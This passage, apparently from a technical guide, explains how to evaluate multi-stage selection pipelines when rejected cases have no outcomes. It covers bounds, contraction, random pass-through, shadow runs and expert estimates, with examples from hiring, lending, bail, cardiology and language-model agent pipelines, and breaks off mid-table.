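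*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) provides estimators for a broad class of limits on how far selected and unselected cases may differ. It recommends that researchers report bounds on a model's performance under limits they can justify from knowledge of the field.

The method is harder to apply to the screen. To use a limit on the odds, the analyst needs the success rate among accepted cases with the same recorded data, and there are no such cases below a fixed cutoff. The analyst has to extrapolate that rate first, so any error in the extrapolation carries over into the bounds.

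### Certified bounds on the worst errors

Missing outcomes are especially a problem for an organisation that cares about a model's worst errors, because those may all be among the rejected cases. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses the same factor Γ to derive bounds on *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average loss among a chosen share of cases with the largest losses, such as the worst 5%.

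Known outcomes may not be enough to tell which of two models is better. In one example, only 25% of cases have known outcomes, half of them good and half bad. One model predicts "bad" for every case and another predicts "good" for every case, so each is wrong on half of the known cases. If every hidden outcome is bad, the first model has an average loss of 0.25 on its worst half of all cases, and the second has an average loss of 1. If every hidden outcome is good, the two losses are swapped.

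More data of the same kind reduces only part of the uncertainty. In Mansouri's simulations with Γ = 2, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases cut the average width of the certified interval from 0.614 to 0.147. Of that width, 0.095 came from the hidden outcomes and would remain with unlimited data.

Mansouri also tested the method on LendingClub loans with known repayment outcomes. In each of 20 runs, Mansouri hid about 55% of the outcomes in a way that depended on the outcomes themselves, with a true Γ of 3, and then compared three models in pairs at two tail levels. With Γ set to 1, which amounts to assuming that outcomes are missing at random, the method ranked the models in all 120 comparisons and got 16 wrong. With Γ set to 3 and only the worst 5% of losses considered, it ranked the models correctly in 37 of 60 comparisons and left the other 23 undecided.

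This result depends on knowing the true value of Γ, which a real lender would not know. When Mansouri assumed any tested value below 2, none of the estimated intervals contained the true CVaR. Even with the correct Γ, the intervals contained the true CVaR in only 11 to 14 of the 20 runs per model. This rose to 19 or 20 only after Mansouri widened the intervals to allow for sampling error.

Including rejected applicants can also change how models rank, even when unrecorded information played no part in the lender's decisions. Of the 390,644 LendingClub applications from 2012, 53,367 became loans with known outcomes. On those loans alone, a model trained to give extra weight to defaults had the lowest tail risk. When tail risk was estimated for all applicants with Γ = 1, which assumes no influence from unrecorded information, gradient boosting had the lowest, and two of the three pairwise rankings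 reversed. This estimate is shaky because 180,903 applicants had credit scores below 660, a range in which the lender had made no loans.

Learning some of the hidden outcomes can narrow the bounds quickly. In the experiment with hidden repayments, Mansouri revealed about 16% of them and removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity by choosing the cases that could change the tail estimate most, compared with 16% when choosing cases at random. Mansouri could reveal these outcomes because the repayments had happened and the experiment had hidden them, but a rejected applicant has no repayment outcome to reveal.

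### Changes that help whatever the missing outcomes are

Evaluators can sometimes show that a rule should change without knowing any of the missing outcomes. Suppose the current rule rejects everyone with a certain set of recorded characteristics. Recruiters overrode the rule for 70 of 100 such applicants, and 60 of the 70 did well. At worst, the other 30 would all have failed. Even then, accepting all 100 would have been better than rejecting them all, with 40 errors instead of 60.

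Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, turn this reasoning into a general test for two groups of people. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong yes-or-no decisions in each group and fairness by the gap between the groups' acceptance rates. A result is on the *fairness–accuracy frontier* if no other rule can improve one of these measures without worsening another.

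Liu and colleagues test the current rule by filling in every missing outcome so that the rule's decision is correct. This is the best case for the current rule and therefore the hardest for any challenger. If a challenger still makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the acceptance gap, it will do so whatever the missing outcomes are. They also show how to find the challenger with the largest guaranteed improvement. If no challenger passes, the current rule could be on the frontier, but the data do not prove that it is.

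The test assumes nothing about why outcomes are missing, but it requires the data to contain both good and bad outcomes for every profile, which an organisation can check. A screen with a fixed cutoff fails this check. The test also needs many known outcomes, because a guaranteed improvement can come only from profiles where more than half of a group's cases have a known outcome that contradicts the current decision. In the running example, only 2% of applications overall have known outcomes, so the test is unlikely to find such evidence against the screen. It is more likely to find evidence against the panel, since 40% of the applicants the panel sees have known outcomes. Liu and colleagues have not yet applied the method to real data.

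If outcomes are missing at random and every profile has a reasonable chance of acceptance, the frontier can be estimated exactly instead.

### Contraction

Differences in strictness between reviewers provide another source of evidence. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced *contraction*, which uses the most lenient reviewer's cases to simulate a stricter rule. The steps are as follows.

1. Assign cases to reviewers at random, so that each reviewer gets a comparable set.
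2. Find the reviewer who accepts the largest share.
3. Use the model under test to score the cases that this reviewer accepted.
4. Turn the lowest-scoring acceptances into rejections until the acceptance rate matches that of a stricter reviewer.
5. Compare the outcomes of the cases that remain with the outcomes of the stricter reviewer's acceptances.

Suppose five reviewers replace the panel, and each gets 100 of the 500 applicants. One reviewer accepts 60 and the other four accept 35 each, so the total is still 200.

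| Rule, per 100 applicants | Accepted | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lenient reviewer | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Average of the four strict reviewers | 35 | 27 | 8 |
| Lenient reviewer, then the model's top 35 | 35 | 30 | 5 |

Every outcome in the table is known, so the comparison needs no imputation. The model's choices led to 30 successes and the strict reviewers' choices led to 27. However, the difference has a standard error of about five, so the organisation would need more than ten times as many cases to be confident that the difference is real.

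The last row describes a lenient reviewer and a model working together. If the model worked alone, its top 35 of the 100 applicants might include 10 whom the lenient reviewer rejected, so their outcomes are unknown. If 22 of the other 25 did well, the model alone would accept between 22 and 32 good applicants, and could be better or worse than the strict reviewers. The organisation can count these disagreements by using the model to score the applicants the lenient reviewer rejected. Contraction estimates the model's own performance well only if there are few disagreements. It also can't evaluate rules that accept more than 60% of applicants, because the most lenient reviewer accepted only 60%.

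Random assignment is the assumption that matters most. An organisation can partly test it by comparing the recorded characteristics of each reviewer's cases, but the cases could still differ in ways that were not recorded. If reviewers choose their own cases, or managers send the difficult ones to the most experienced reviewer, the comparison between reviewers is unreliable.

In an AI pipeline, differences in leniency can come from human reviewers or from versions of an agent with stricter and looser instructions, provided that the system assigns cases to them at random. They can also come from a period when the screen had a lower cutoff, but this evidence is weaker because the applicants in that period may have differed. With any of these sources, the organisation needs outcomes for the extra cases that the more lenient reviewer, version or cutoff passes. If a later stage rejects most of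 those cases, most of these outcomes will still be missing.

### The bail study

The best-known use of contraction is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail in New York City by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). It used records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of them before trial, and the main outcome was whether a released defendant failed to appear in court. Judges see a defendant's demeanour and hear arguments, neither of which is in the data, so outcomes were probably not missing at random.

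The researchers trained an algorithm to predict failure to appear. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear. This part of the result uses only observed outcomes.

For contraction, the researchers grouped judges by leniency. Courts assigned judges through work schedules, so judges in the same borough and period saw similar defendants. The algorithm started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and chose whom else to detain. It could match the lower failure rate of stricter judges while detaining about half as many additional people as they did.

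The study's most quoted figures came from a different calculation, which estimated what would happen if the algorithm made all the decisions. Failures to appear could fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear. The algorithm would release some people whom judges had detained, so the researchers had to impute those people's outcomes from similar defendants who were released. The figures therefore depend on an assumption about unrecorded information that contraction does not need. The contraction result is more secure, but it applies only to policies that detain more people than the most lenient judges did.

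### Comparing two systems in a randomised trial

An organisation that randomly assigns cases to two versions of a stage can measure the difference in their errors exactly, even though it never learns how many good cases each version missed. D'Amour explains this result, which comes from Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025).

Suppose reviewers who see an agent's report accept 40 of every 100 applicants, and 32 of these do well. Reviewers without the report also accept 40, and 28 do well. Let N be the unknown number of applicants per 100 who would do well if accepted. Random assignment makes N the same in both groups, apart from chance. Reviewers with the report wrongly reject N − 32 applicants, and reviewers without it wrongly reject N − 28. The report therefore leads to four fewer wrong rejections per 100 applicants whatever N is, as well as four fewer wrong acceptances.

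The method assumes that an applicant's outcome depends only on whether they were accepted, not on how the reviewer reached the decision or what happened to other applicants. The first condition could fail if managers treat recruits differently when they know an AI system recommended them. Hiding this from the managers would help. The second could fail if recruits work together and affect one another's performance.

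For a model that has made no live decisions, the method gives only bounds. The uncertainty comes from cases that the model would accept but the live system rejected. Combining data from two live systems reduces this uncertainty. Suppose the model would accept 40 of every 100 applicants. A careful group of reviewers accepted 25 of those 40, of whom 23 did well and 2 did badly. A more lenient group, reviewing a comparable 100 applicants, accepted 28 of the 40 that the model would accept, of whom 20 did well and 8 did badly.

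The lenient reviewers' outcomes alone imply that at least 20 of the model's 40 choices are good and at least 8 are bad, so between 20 and 32 are good. The careful reviewers' outcomes raise the minimum to 23, which narrows the range to 23 to 32. D'Amour notes that combining reviewers in this way gives tighter bounds than using only the most lenient decision-maker, the approach *The Selective Labels Problem* had proposed.

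### Selection models

Contraction cannot evaluate acceptance rates above that of the most lenient reviewer. The economist James Heckman developed a method in the 1970s that goes beyond this limit by modelling the unrecorded information. This *selection model* has one equation for whether a case is accepted and another for its outcome. It allows the unexplained parts of the two equations to correlate, so that a reviewer's unrecorded reasons can also predict the outcome.

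In the simplest version, a reviewer accepts the share a of applicants who look best on some unrecorded impression. If the impression and the performance ratings are jointly normal, the average rating among accepted applicants is

μ + c × λ(a).

μ is the average rating that all applicants would get, and c measures how strongly the impression predicts performance. λ(a) is the average of the values in the top fraction a of a standard normal distribution, which is 0.64 for the top 60% and 1.06 for the top 35%.

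An analyst cannot separate μ from c with only one reviewer, but can with two if applicants are randomly assigned between them. If applicants accepted by the lenient reviewer have an average rating of 0.32 and those accepted by the strict reviewer average 0.53, then c = (0.53 − 0.32) / (1.06 − 0.64) = 0.50 and μ = 0.32 − 0.50 × 0.64 = 0. The lenient reviewer's rejected applicants would then have averaged −0.48, whereas imputing their ratings from the accepted applicants would have given 0.32.

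This works because the choice of reviewer affects who gets in but has no direct effect on later performance. Selection models need a variable with this property. Without one, the estimate depends entirely on the assumption of normality, and small departures from normality can cause large errors. The screen's score lacks this property because it is supposed to predict performance. A reviewer's workload on the day might have it, if workload affects strictness and is unrelated to the applicants.

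An organisation can check that reviewers differ in strictness, but it can't fully test whether the choice of reviewer itself affects performance, as it would if reviewers later managed the people they accepted. The model also assumes that all reviewers are equally perceptive. Having three or more reviewers allows a partial test, since their average ratings should fall on a straight line when plotted against λ(a). The assumption of normality can't be tested for applicants whom every reviewer would reject.

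Chang and Wiens use a related idea to correct for the under-testing of some groups of patients. They assume that a patient's group affects whether doctors order a test but, given the other recorded facts, does not affect the disease. Their expectation-maximisation algorithm fills in untested patients' outcomes with its current predictions, then adjusts the predictions so that risk multiplied by the probability of testing agrees with the recorded labels. The method addresses bias between groups, but it still assumes that doctors' decisions depend only on recorded facts and the patient's group, so it would not correct for unrecorded information such as a phone call.

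### Choosing an outcome that the inputs can predict

Another approach is to change the outcome that the model predicts, as the heart-attack study by Schubert and colleagues suggests. Their models did worse than chance among untested patients, and they trace this failure to combining heart conditions that show on an ECG with conditions that may not.

Selective testing can make a condition look predictable even though it is invisible on the ECG and should only make prediction harder. Doctors test patients with reassuring ECGs mainly when something else is alarming, so the tested patients in this group have the invisible condition unusually often. The disease rates below follow from the settings of one of the study's simulations, in which invisible cases make up 70% of all disease.

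| Patients | Most reassuring ECG | Most alarming ECG |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 35% | 56% |
| Tested | 75% | 56% |
| Untested | 14% | 56% |

A model that learned the tested patients' rates perfectly would rank the reassuring ECG as more dangerous, although the opposite is true among untested patients. In this simulation, the model's AUROC among untested patients was 0.38. The reversal required both selective testing and enough invisible disease. When testing was fully selective, the AUROC fell below 0.5 once invisible cases made up about 35% to 40% of the total.

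Schubert and colleagues then tried to repair the model by giving more weight to tested patients who resembled untested ones. Weights based on the ECG alone left the AUROC at 0.378. Weights based on the true probability of testing, which depended partly on the clinical sign missing from the model's inputs, raised it to 0.638. Training the model only on the visible kind of disease also raised it to 0.638, and doesn't require knowing how doctors chose whom to test. However, that model gave less accurate probabilities because it did not account for the invisible cases.

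Real data showed a similar pattern. The researchers trained models on patients at a hospital in Chongqing who had all had an invasive test, then applied the models to untested emergency patients elsewhere. The AUROC for major cardiac events within 30 days was 0.709 for a model trained on blocked arteries, which often show on the ECG. It was 0.517 for a model trained on a mixture of conditions and 0.310 for one trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG. The rate of cardiac events rose from 2.7% in the lowest tenth of scores to 30.5% in the highest with the blocked-artery model, but fell from 34.3% to 5.7% with the unstable-angina model.

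Some of the reversal for unstable angina may come from its definition. The diagnosis excludes heart attacks, so among patients who have had the invasive test, ECG signs of a heart attack make unstable angina less likely. A model could learn this even if doctors' unrecorded reasons for testing had no effect. The simulation isolates the effect of selection better than the hospital data do.

The approach assumes that the inputs contain information about the chosen outcome, and that the relationship between them is the same for selected and rejected cases. Good accuracy on selected cases is not enough to confirm this, because the models that failed on untested patients had done well on tested ones. The researchers could detect the failure only because hospital records showed what later happened to untested patients.

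If overall success depends partly on qualities that only an interview reveals, the equivalent for a screen that reads application files might be to predict only whether an applicant's technical work meets the required standard. The interview panel would then need to assess the other qualities, and evidence that the screen predicts the standard of technical work would not establish that it predicts overall success.

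## Obtaining outcomes for rejected cases

The most direct way to learn how many good applicants a screen rejects is to accept some of the applicants it would reject and see how they do. *Random pass-through* means letting a random sample of cases continue past a stage that would reject them. Suppose the organisation picks 100 of the screen's 8,000 rejected applications at random and accepts them all. A year later, 8 have turned out well. Each sampled application stands for 80 rejected ones, so the estimate is 8 × 80 = 640 good applications among the 8,000. The 95% interval around that 8% runs from 3.5% to 15.2%, or roughly 280 to 1,210 applications.

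That interval is wide, but it can distinguish between the two imaginary pipelines described at the start, which the success rate of accepted applicants could not. The skilled screen rejected 500 good applications, which is inside the interval, and the lottery screen rejected 1,600, which is outside it.

The estimate holds even if the stage rejected people for unrecorded reasons, because the rejected cases that continued were chosen at random. Outcomes for rejected cases are therefore missing at random by design, so the analyst doesn't have to assume this.

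### Drawing and weighting the sample

The probability of passing need not be the same for every case, but the organisation must know it. If π is the probability that a case gets through and Y is 1 for a good outcome and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of good cases is

Σ Y / π,

summed over the cases with outcomes. This is *inverse-probability weighting*. A case with a 5% chance of getting through appears in one draw out of 20 and counts as 20 cases when it does, so over many draws it counts once on average.

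*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (Manapat, 2018) describes how the payments company Stripe used this method to check a model that blocks fraudulent card payments. In its made-up example, the model would block 100,000 of a million payments, and the company lets a random 5% of those through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 prove fraudulent, which implies 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds scored too low to be blocked. The model's recall is therefore 80,000 / 90,000, or 89%.

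The hiring organisation needs a second sample to calculate its screen's recall, because the agent and the panel rejected 1,800 of the 2,000 applicants whom the screen passed. Suppose the organisation also accepts 100 of those 1,800 at random and 75 do well. This implies that 1,350 of the 1,800 are good applicants, and adding the 150 known successes gives 1,500. The screen itself rejected an estimated 640 good applicants, so its recall is 1,500 / 2,140, or 70%. Given the uncertainty about the 640 alone, recall could be anywhere from 55% to 84%.

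Stripe's system logged each payment's score, its probability of being allowed through, the decision the model would have made and the decision that took effect. With these records, an analyst can test other cutoffs on the same outcomes, or test other models by having them score the same cases. A hiring system should use software to draw the random sample after the stage has decided, so that nobody can add a favoured candidate to it.

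Manapat also warns that the sampled units must be independent. A fraudster may try one card ten times in a row, so Stripe would need to let through or block the whole payment session. An organisation that receives several applications from one person should likewise sample by person rather than by application.

### Skipping the later stages or facing them

In the example, the 100 people skipped the agent and the panel, so their outcomes measure the screen's own errors. If they had gone through the later stages, the sample would instead measure how many successes the whole pipeline loses because of the screen, which is usually a smaller number.

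Suppose the agent and the panel would have accepted 10 of the 100, and 3 of those 10 did well. Removing the screen would then add about 3 × 80 = 240 successes, with an interval of roughly 50 to 680. The agent or the panel would have rejected the other five good applicants anyway. The estimate assumes that the agent and the panel could review 8,000 more files as carefully as they do now, and that the organisation has room for about 800 more people.

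One sample can supply both figures if the agent and the panel assess all 100 people and record their decisions, and everyone then goes through regardless. The assessors should not know which applicants are in the sample. The managers who later rate performance should not know either, because they might judge someone more harshly if they knew that person would have been rejected.

Random pass-through at several stages makes the weights grow quickly. If the screen randomly passes 1 in 80 of its rejects and the agent passes 1 in 10, an applicant whom both would have rejected gets through with a probability of 1 in 800, so each success in that group adds 800 to the estimated number of successes.

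### Sampling near the cutoff

Rejected cases that nearly passed are more likely to turn out well than other rejected cases, so approving a sample of them does less harm. Their outcomes also provide the evidence needed to decide whether to relax the cutoff slightly. Manapat recommends letting through more payments that score just above the blocking threshold and very few that score far above it.

The drawback is that we learn less about everyone else. Suppose 20% of the 2,000 rejected applications that scored just below the cutoff are good, but only 4% of the other 6,000 are. The table shows standard errors for several ways of dividing 100 outcomes between these two groups.

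| Outcomes near the cutoff | Outcomes further below | Standard error, 400 good cases near the cutoff | Standard error, all 640 good cases |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 75 | 160 | 210 |
| 40 | 60 | 126 | 198 |
| 80 | 20 | 89 | 278 |
| 100 | 0 | 80 | cannot be estimated |

Moderately favouring cases near the cutoff improves both estimates. With 80 outcomes near the cutoff, the estimate for that group improves further, but the estimated total becomes less reliable because the 20 outcomes further below would include no successes in about 44% of samples, and a single success would add 300 to the total. Stripe had the same problem when it tracked its model over a rolling 90-day window. A payment let through with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000, so the estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

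Without outcomes from applications further below the cutoff, the total could be anywhere from 400 to 6,400. Some of the worst errors may be among these low-scoring applications. For example, if the screen cannot read a certain file format and scores every application in that format zero, a sample taken near the cutoff will never include them.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers that investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud. It proposes choosing claims at random in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud, so that even low-scoring claims are sometimes investigated. In its simulations this led to correct learning over time, although the paper leaves the proof for future work.

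### Lenders that accepted people they would have refused

The lender Monedo approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of these loans defaulted, compared with 39% of those Monedo had approved in the normal way. Monedo normally approved between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the random loans represent all its applicants, between 73% and 84% of the people it normally refused would have defaulted.

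Kozodoi and colleagues used the random sample to check cheaper ways of evaluating a credit model. Estimates of the model's AUC from accepted loans alone were typically off by 0.123. Giving more weight to accepted applicants who resembled the rejected ones did not reduce the error, which was 0.128. The best method randomly assigned each rejected applicant a provisional outcome, using a probability from an existing score, and averaged the results over many draws. Its error was 0.011.

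That result favours imputation, but Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so unrecorded information probably played little part in them. In simulations where people overrode some of the model's decisions for unrecorded reasons, the method became less accurate, though it still did better than using accepted loans alone. Without the random loans, nobody could have known which method to trust for this lender.

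*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes an experiment at a South African lender. Loan officers first sorted rejected applicants into hopeless and marginal cases. A computer then randomly chose some of the marginal applicants for the officers to approve. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa* puts the sample at 787 rejected applicants. The extra loans appeared to be profitable, but much less so than the lender's normal loans. *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* describes a similar experiment by the same researchers with a lender in Manila.

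The loan officers had a financial incentive to avoid risk and made only 53% of the loans the computer told them to approve. Karlan and Zinman could still measure the effect of credit on applicants by comparing everyone the computer had picked with everyone it had not. Validating a screen is harder when staff don't follow the assignments. If managers accepted only 53 of 100 sampled applicants and 8 did well, the success rate for the full 100 could be anywhere from 8% to 55%, because the other 47 outcomes are missing and the managers' judgement determined which ones.

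### Cost, harm and consent

Accepting 100 rejected applicants would take up half of the organisation's 200 places. At the normal success rate, those places would have produced 75 successes, but the sample produces only 8. Spreading the sample over several years would take fewer places each year. A sample of only 10 would be almost useless, because one success would give an interval of about 20 to 3,560 missed applications. A sample of 400 with the same 8% success rate as the sample of 100 would narrow the interval to roughly 440 to 890.

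Random decisions do far less harm when each one matters little. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulated test environment for debt collection, making 8% of decisions at random for nine months lowered the system's score by 0.57% in one simulated world and 0.49% in another. According to Manapat, Stripe controls the cost of random decisions with a budget, such as $10,000 a month in fraud that the company knowingly allows.

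The people in the sample also bear some of the risk. The South African loans carried an annual interest rate of 200%. Karlan and Zinman found that applicants the computer picked were more likely to keep their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to go hungry over the following 6 to 12 months. But they also had more symptoms of depression and stress. A person hired at random might leave a secure job for one they are likely to lose.

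The South African lender told neither group that chance had played a part. An organisation could instead tell every applicant in advance that it accepts a small share at random, without saying who. People can then choose whether to apply, but someone deciding whether to resign from another job might reasonably want to know more. Telling them could change how they perform. A short paid trial would reduce the harm, although success in a trial is a different criterion from success over a year.

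Some cases, such as a surgeon without a licence, should never pass at random. The organisation should define these exclusions before drawing the sample, and its estimate will not cover the excluded cases. The South African results similarly apply only to marginal applicants.

### Running rejected cases without acting on them

A *shadow run* puts rejected cases through the later stages without acting on the results. The organisation could have its agent investigate 500 of the 8,000 rejected job applications, chosen at random. If the agent would pass 25 of them, it would pass about 400 of the 8,000. The run requires only the agent's time.

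The screen and the agent disagreed on the 400 cases, and the shadow run does not show which was right. Their agreement on the other 7,600 does not confirm that the screen was correct either, particularly if both stages use the same language model and make the same errors. Human review of a sample of automated rejections has the same limitation.

Shadow runs do reveal outcomes when the criterion can be computed. For example, a program can be run against its tests even if the pipeline rejected it. *From Relevance to Execution Utility* (He, Wen et al., 2026) studies a stage that decides whether a language-model agent should attempt a task with a given bundle of "skills" (packages of instructions and code). The stage predicts whether the attempt will pass any of the task's automatic tests. The researchers ran all 288 combinations of task and bundle, including those the stage would have skipped.

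They could therefore measure exactly what skipping would have lost. On tasks it had not seen in training, the stage skipped 68% of the runs and kept 61% of the total reward, which was based on the share of tests passed. It skipped 44% of the runs that would have earned any reward. The complete results also showed that the previous stage, which chose the skills by their relevance to the task, used relevance scores that predicted success no better than chance (AUROC 0.447).

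He and colleagues also simulated a stage that learned only from the runs it allowed. Its AUROC was 0.557. Letting through a random 10% of the skipped runs raised this to 0.591, letting through half raised it to 0.674, and making every result visible raised it to 0.745. The figures varied considerably with how the researchers split the tasks, so the gain at 10% is uncertain, but the overall upward trend is clear.

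Some outcomes also happen without the organisation's involvement. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) examines an automated trading system that can follow the market price of a crypto token after deciding not to buy it. An investment fund could similarly check whether the companies it turned down are still in business, but there is no comparable record for a rejected job applicant. Token prices and company survival don't show exactly what would have happened after an acceptance, since a purchase can move a price and an investment can keep a company alive.

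### Asking experts what would have happened

When nobody can obtain the outcome, experts can estimate it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. Nobody knows whether 1,429 of them would have recovered, in many cases because doctors withdrew life support. Three to five experts read a summary of each of these cases. They estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued, choosing from seven probability ranges.

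The researchers trained models that gave different amounts of weight to the experts' estimates. The models that used these estimates also gave extra weight to known poor outcomes. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

| Model | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
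|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate use of experts' estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Heavy use of experts' estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three models have practically identical AUROCs. But for patients with unknown outcomes, the first model's predicted chance of recovery differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points. An evaluation limited to known outcomes would not have shown this difference.

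The third model agrees closely with the experts, but its probabilities are very inaccurate for patients with known outcomes. Of those patients, 68% recovered, so predicting 68% for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.218. The model seems to have matched the experts largely by predicting a low chance of recovery for almost everybody.

Shen and colleagues do not treat the experts' estimates as the truth, and their study measures agreement with expert opinion rather than validity. The experts may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment. Asking them to judge some cases with known outcomes, without telling them the results, would show how accurate they are on those cases, but they could still be less accurate on the rejected ones.

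The hiring organisation could ask experienced recruiters to estimate how a sample of rejected applicants would have performed. If the recruiters think far more than 640 of the 8,000 would have done well, the organisation has reason to look more closely at the screen or at the recruiters.

### Comparisons with a known right answer

Another substitute is to construct cases so that the right decision is known in advance. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) started from 186 real job descriptions. For each one, a language model wrote a résumé that met all the required qualifications. It then produced better versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications and worse versions by removing one to three required ones. Nine models from 2025 or earlier compared the résumés in pairs and could choose one or abstain.

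The table shows how often some of the models chose the better candidate. Each range covers résumés written by two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

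Most errors were abstentions. In the median model, only 7% of errors were choices of the worse candidate. A screen that sends unclear cases to a person could therefore do better than these figures suggest, while one that must decide every case would turn some abstentions into wrong choices.

The researchers also built pairs with equal qualifications that differed only in wording and in signs of race or gender. The right response was to abstain, but most models picked a candidate in more than 10% of these pairs. When the signs were explicit, such as an award from a professional association for one group, the models wrongly preferred white men in 14% of cases and the other groups in 24% on average.

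Castleman and colleagues call the first measure "criterion validity", but its criterion is the answer built into each pair, not anyone's performance in the job. The test shows whether a model detects the listed qualifications, and a model could get a perfect score even if those qualifications had nothing to do with performance. The researchers describe good results as necessary but not sufficient. On real résumés, anonymised and taken from Reddit, the share of correct choices fell by 9 percentage points on average.

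The method still takes little effort and can catch a bad screen before it rejects anyone. An organisation can run it on its own job descriptions and repeat it whenever the model or the prompt changes. A screen that often prefers the applicant who lacks a required qualification has failed, and the organisation can establish this without a year-long follow-up.

### Spending a limited budget of outcomes

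An organisation that can afford only 100 outcomes has to decide which cases to spend them on. In the experiment with hidden loan repayments, Mansouri used a simple ranking to find the outcomes that would reveal most about a model's worst errors. For each hidden outcome, Mansouri calculates

value per unit of cost = s × d / κ.

Here s is the width of the range of possible probabilities of a good outcome under the assumed odds limit Γ, d is the difference the outcome would make to the model's loss above a chosen threshold, and κ is the cost of obtaining the outcome. The full formula also divides by the share of cases in the tail, which does not affect the ranking.

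The next table applies this with Γ = 2, squared error as the loss and a threshold of 0.3. The second column is the success rate among accepted cases with the same recorded data.

| Model's prediction | Success rate of similar accepted cases | Cost | s | d | Value per unit of cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
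| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

Checking the last case cannot change the estimate of the model's worst errors, because a prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 whatever the outcome. Many methods would still choose this case first because its prediction is the most uncertain. The best cases to check are those where the model is confident and similar accepted cases suggest it may be wrong.

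In a second experiment, Mansouri retrained the model after each batch of revealed outcomes. The typical width of the remaining range for the model's tail loss fell from 0.097 to 0.035. Targeting gave a slightly lower tail loss on new cases than random choice did (0.854 against 0.868), but a slightly higher average loss (0.136 against 0.135).

This ranking has an important limitation for a pipeline that rejects most of its cases. It assumes that revealing an outcome settles that case but leaves the assumed limits for all the others unchanged. Under this assumption, revealing the outcomes of 100 out of 8,000 rejected applications would leave the other 7,900 as uncertain as before. A random sample of 100, however, supports an estimate for all 8,000, and Mansouri notes that audits with known random selection can establish more than the method assumes.

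An organisation can combine the two approaches by giving every rejected case a known, nonzero chance of selection and raising that chance where an outcome would be more informative or cheaper. Shadow runs help identify those cases. For instance, the organisation could accept all 25 of the rejected applicants whom the agent would have passed in the shadow run, plus a random 25 of the 475 whom it would also have rejected. The shadow run covered one application in 16, so each applicant in the first group would have a weight of 16 and each in the second a weight of 16 × 19 = 304.

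An organisation also has to divide its budget between stages. To estimate the total number of good applications the pipeline misses as precisely as possible, it should obtain outcomes from each stage in proportion to the number of cases the stage rejects times the standard deviation of their outcomes. If 8% of the screen's rejects and half of the agent's and the panel's are good, about 71 of 100 outcomes should come from the screen, 24 from the agent and 5 from the panel. An organisation deciding whether to keep its panel should instead spend most of the budget on the 300 people the panel turned down.

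## How pipelines of language-model agents differ from a series of tests

Most of the methods described so far come from hiring, where each stage is a test or an interview. They assume that the person who reaches the second stage is the same person who took the first test. Stages built from language models can break this assumption and several related ones. Many of the hiring methods still work, but some need changes, and a few shortcuts give badly wrong answers.

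### Agents that rewrite the case

An agent often passes a summary to the next stage, which may never read the original file. If the summary omits an applicant's best project, the next stage assesses the applicant without that information. A cognitive test, by contrast, does not alter what an interviewer later sees.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, measured how far such errors carry through a pipeline. Their pipeline solved arithmetic word problems in four stages, which extracted the facts, set up the calculation, computed the result and formatted the answer. Each later stage received the output of the stage before it, and the researchers varied how many of these stages also had access to the original problem. They ran the same 120 problems with and without a fault in the first stage's output, which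 consisted of a bogus intermediate step and a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | One direct call | Previous output only, no fault | Previous output only, fault | Problem visible to all, no fault | Problem visible to all, fault |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3 | 56.7 | 20.8 | 86.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 | 69.2 | 20.0 | 80.8 | 57.5 |
| Phi-4 | 77.5 | 83.3 | 19.2 | 82.5 | 58.3 |
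| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 |

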